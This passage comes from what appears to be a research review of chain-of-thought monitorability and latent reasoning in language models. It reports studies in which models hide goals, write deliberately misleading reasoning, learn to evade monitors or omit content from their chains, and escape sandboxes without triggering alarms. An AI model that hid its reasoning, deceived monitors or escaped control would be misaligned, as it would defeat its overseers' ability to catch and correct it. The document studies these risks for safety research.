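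Planting a behaviour lets researchers label examples with certainty, which is very hard to do any other way. It also makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because the monitor's designer knows what the harmful reasoning is about and can produce thousands of examples. The paper acknowledges that misalignment may look different when it emerges without a backdoor, and that larger models may spread the information more widely.

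### How complete is the written chain?

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues made the original case for preserving written reasoning, and they already called the opportunity fragile. Their argument is strongest for tasks too long for a model to complete without writing. Several results from 2026 suggest that models can now do more without writing.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 language models to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. They then inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer, using the same filler for every question so that it contained nothing about the problem. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't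 insert the filler themselves through its interface, so the comparison may be biased. Several other models gained nothing.

The filler may help partly by giving the model extra positions at which to compute, like the placeholder tokens in the Coconut controls. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one test on Qwen3-235B the gain persisted when the filler positions couldn't attend to the question, so they couldn't have been used to work on the problem.

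The same study also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a hidden rule to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised compliance from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering the model's accuracy on the other multiplications. This is a fairly weak demonstration of a hidden goal, because a product is odd only when both factors are, so the model only has to check two digits. On two harder rules, filler made no significant difference.

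Written reasoning can also mislead readers when training rewards a model for misleading them. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for solving problems while leading another model to the wrong answer. It learned to state the correct answer early, write a cue such as "wait", and then reason falsely to a wrong conclusion. But when they rewarded it for hiding its work on one question inside the reasoning for another, it found ways to earn the reward without ever hiding the work.

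The most capable models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AI Security Institute report, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

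Part of that increase may come from recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a news report that Astra's new architecture could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identifies the architecture as recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that he also co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asks developers to consider how a design affects monitoring before they adopt it.

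OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model, as well as to some architectural changes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link to perplexity. If ordinary progress in pretraining improves unwritten reasoning, a developer who avoids latent reasoning will slow the loss of the written record but won't prevent it.

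Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their poor control as a safeguard. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve that control. In the AI Security Institute's tests, newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. Those tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in normal use.

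Training can also make chains of thought more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards chains for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models whose chains had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. The reward requires no labels, and because it doesn't use a monitor, it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. The method doesn't carry over simply to continuous thoughts, because a continuous thought can be highly informative about the answer and still mean nothing to a reader.

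### The case for latent reasoning

On the most favourable view, continuous thoughts are compact and mostly decodable. CODI has only six vectors to inspect, and in arithmetic some of them hold intermediate results that researchers can find with a simple lens. A written chain, by contrast, can run to thousands of tokens, some of which may have no effect on the answer.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations of why extra reasoning helps: the content of the written text, the path of the hidden states, and the additional computation regardless of its form. Wang argues that researchers should study hidden states by default, because an answer can be detected in them before it appears in the text and changing them can change the reasoning. If Wang is right, a researcher who examines continuous thoughts is studying the reasoning process itself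 rather than a partial report of it.

Wang argues about where to look for a model's reasoning but says little about how easy that reasoning is to read. He also accepts that written steps matter when the task forces the model to depend on them, and that a written chain is then most useful for monitoring harmful behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together. For example, he cites Coconut's advantage on search problems, but models trained with the same curriculum and no feedback do almost as well.

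Researchers have also had most of their decoding success with small models that learned from written solutions. Without that training, CODI's thoughts became unreadable. Huginn, which learned to loop during pretraining without written steps to imitate, has been much harder to decode. A large model that develops latent reasoning during pretraining might resemble Huginn more than CODI.

### The case for keeping the written record

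The opposing view is that latent reasoning removes the one record that anyone can read. After an incident, an outside investigator can read a log of written reasoning without the model's weights, and can notice a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. Probes and lenses require the weights and can't reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. The AI Security Institute's sandbox tests, as reported by 凤凰网科技, give some idea of what oversight is like without access to the reasoning. When a monitor saw only actions, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, and comes from a pre-release version without its usual safeguards.

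Better tools for reading hidden states would weaken this argument but not remove it. Ferreira and colleagues cite several recent methods that translate a model's activations into free-form text, including one designed to audit reasoning models for deception. Developers can also apply such methods to models that reason in writing and check the translation against the written chain, which they can't do with a latent model because its reasoning isn't written down.

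Monitoring of written and latent reasoning can fail together if training teaches a model to avoid its monitors. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to obscure their written reasoning under such training, and attacks that let harmful activity evade probes. It is not yet known whether continuous thoughts would remain as easy to monitor after reinforcement learning.

### The risk of false interpretations

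A third concern is that people can easily read more into latent reasoning than the evidence supports. Researchers have interpreted a model's probabilities as parallel search, though a model without feedback also produces them, and have interpreted Ouro's changing answers as faithful revision. The account of planning and suppression in *Ulterior Motives* may be another example, if its probes detect only the trigger. Readers of decoded numbers also have to fill in the missing operators, and can easily choose ones that make sense whether or not the model used them.

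Written chains can also mislead, because their fluency makes them persuasive. The model trained to write false reasoning after "wait" produced text that misled another model. But a reader can test a written step directly by editing it and letting the model continue. To run the equivalent test on a continuous thought, a researcher must first find which change to the vector corresponds to the intended change in meaning, then show that the model could have reached the edited state on its own.
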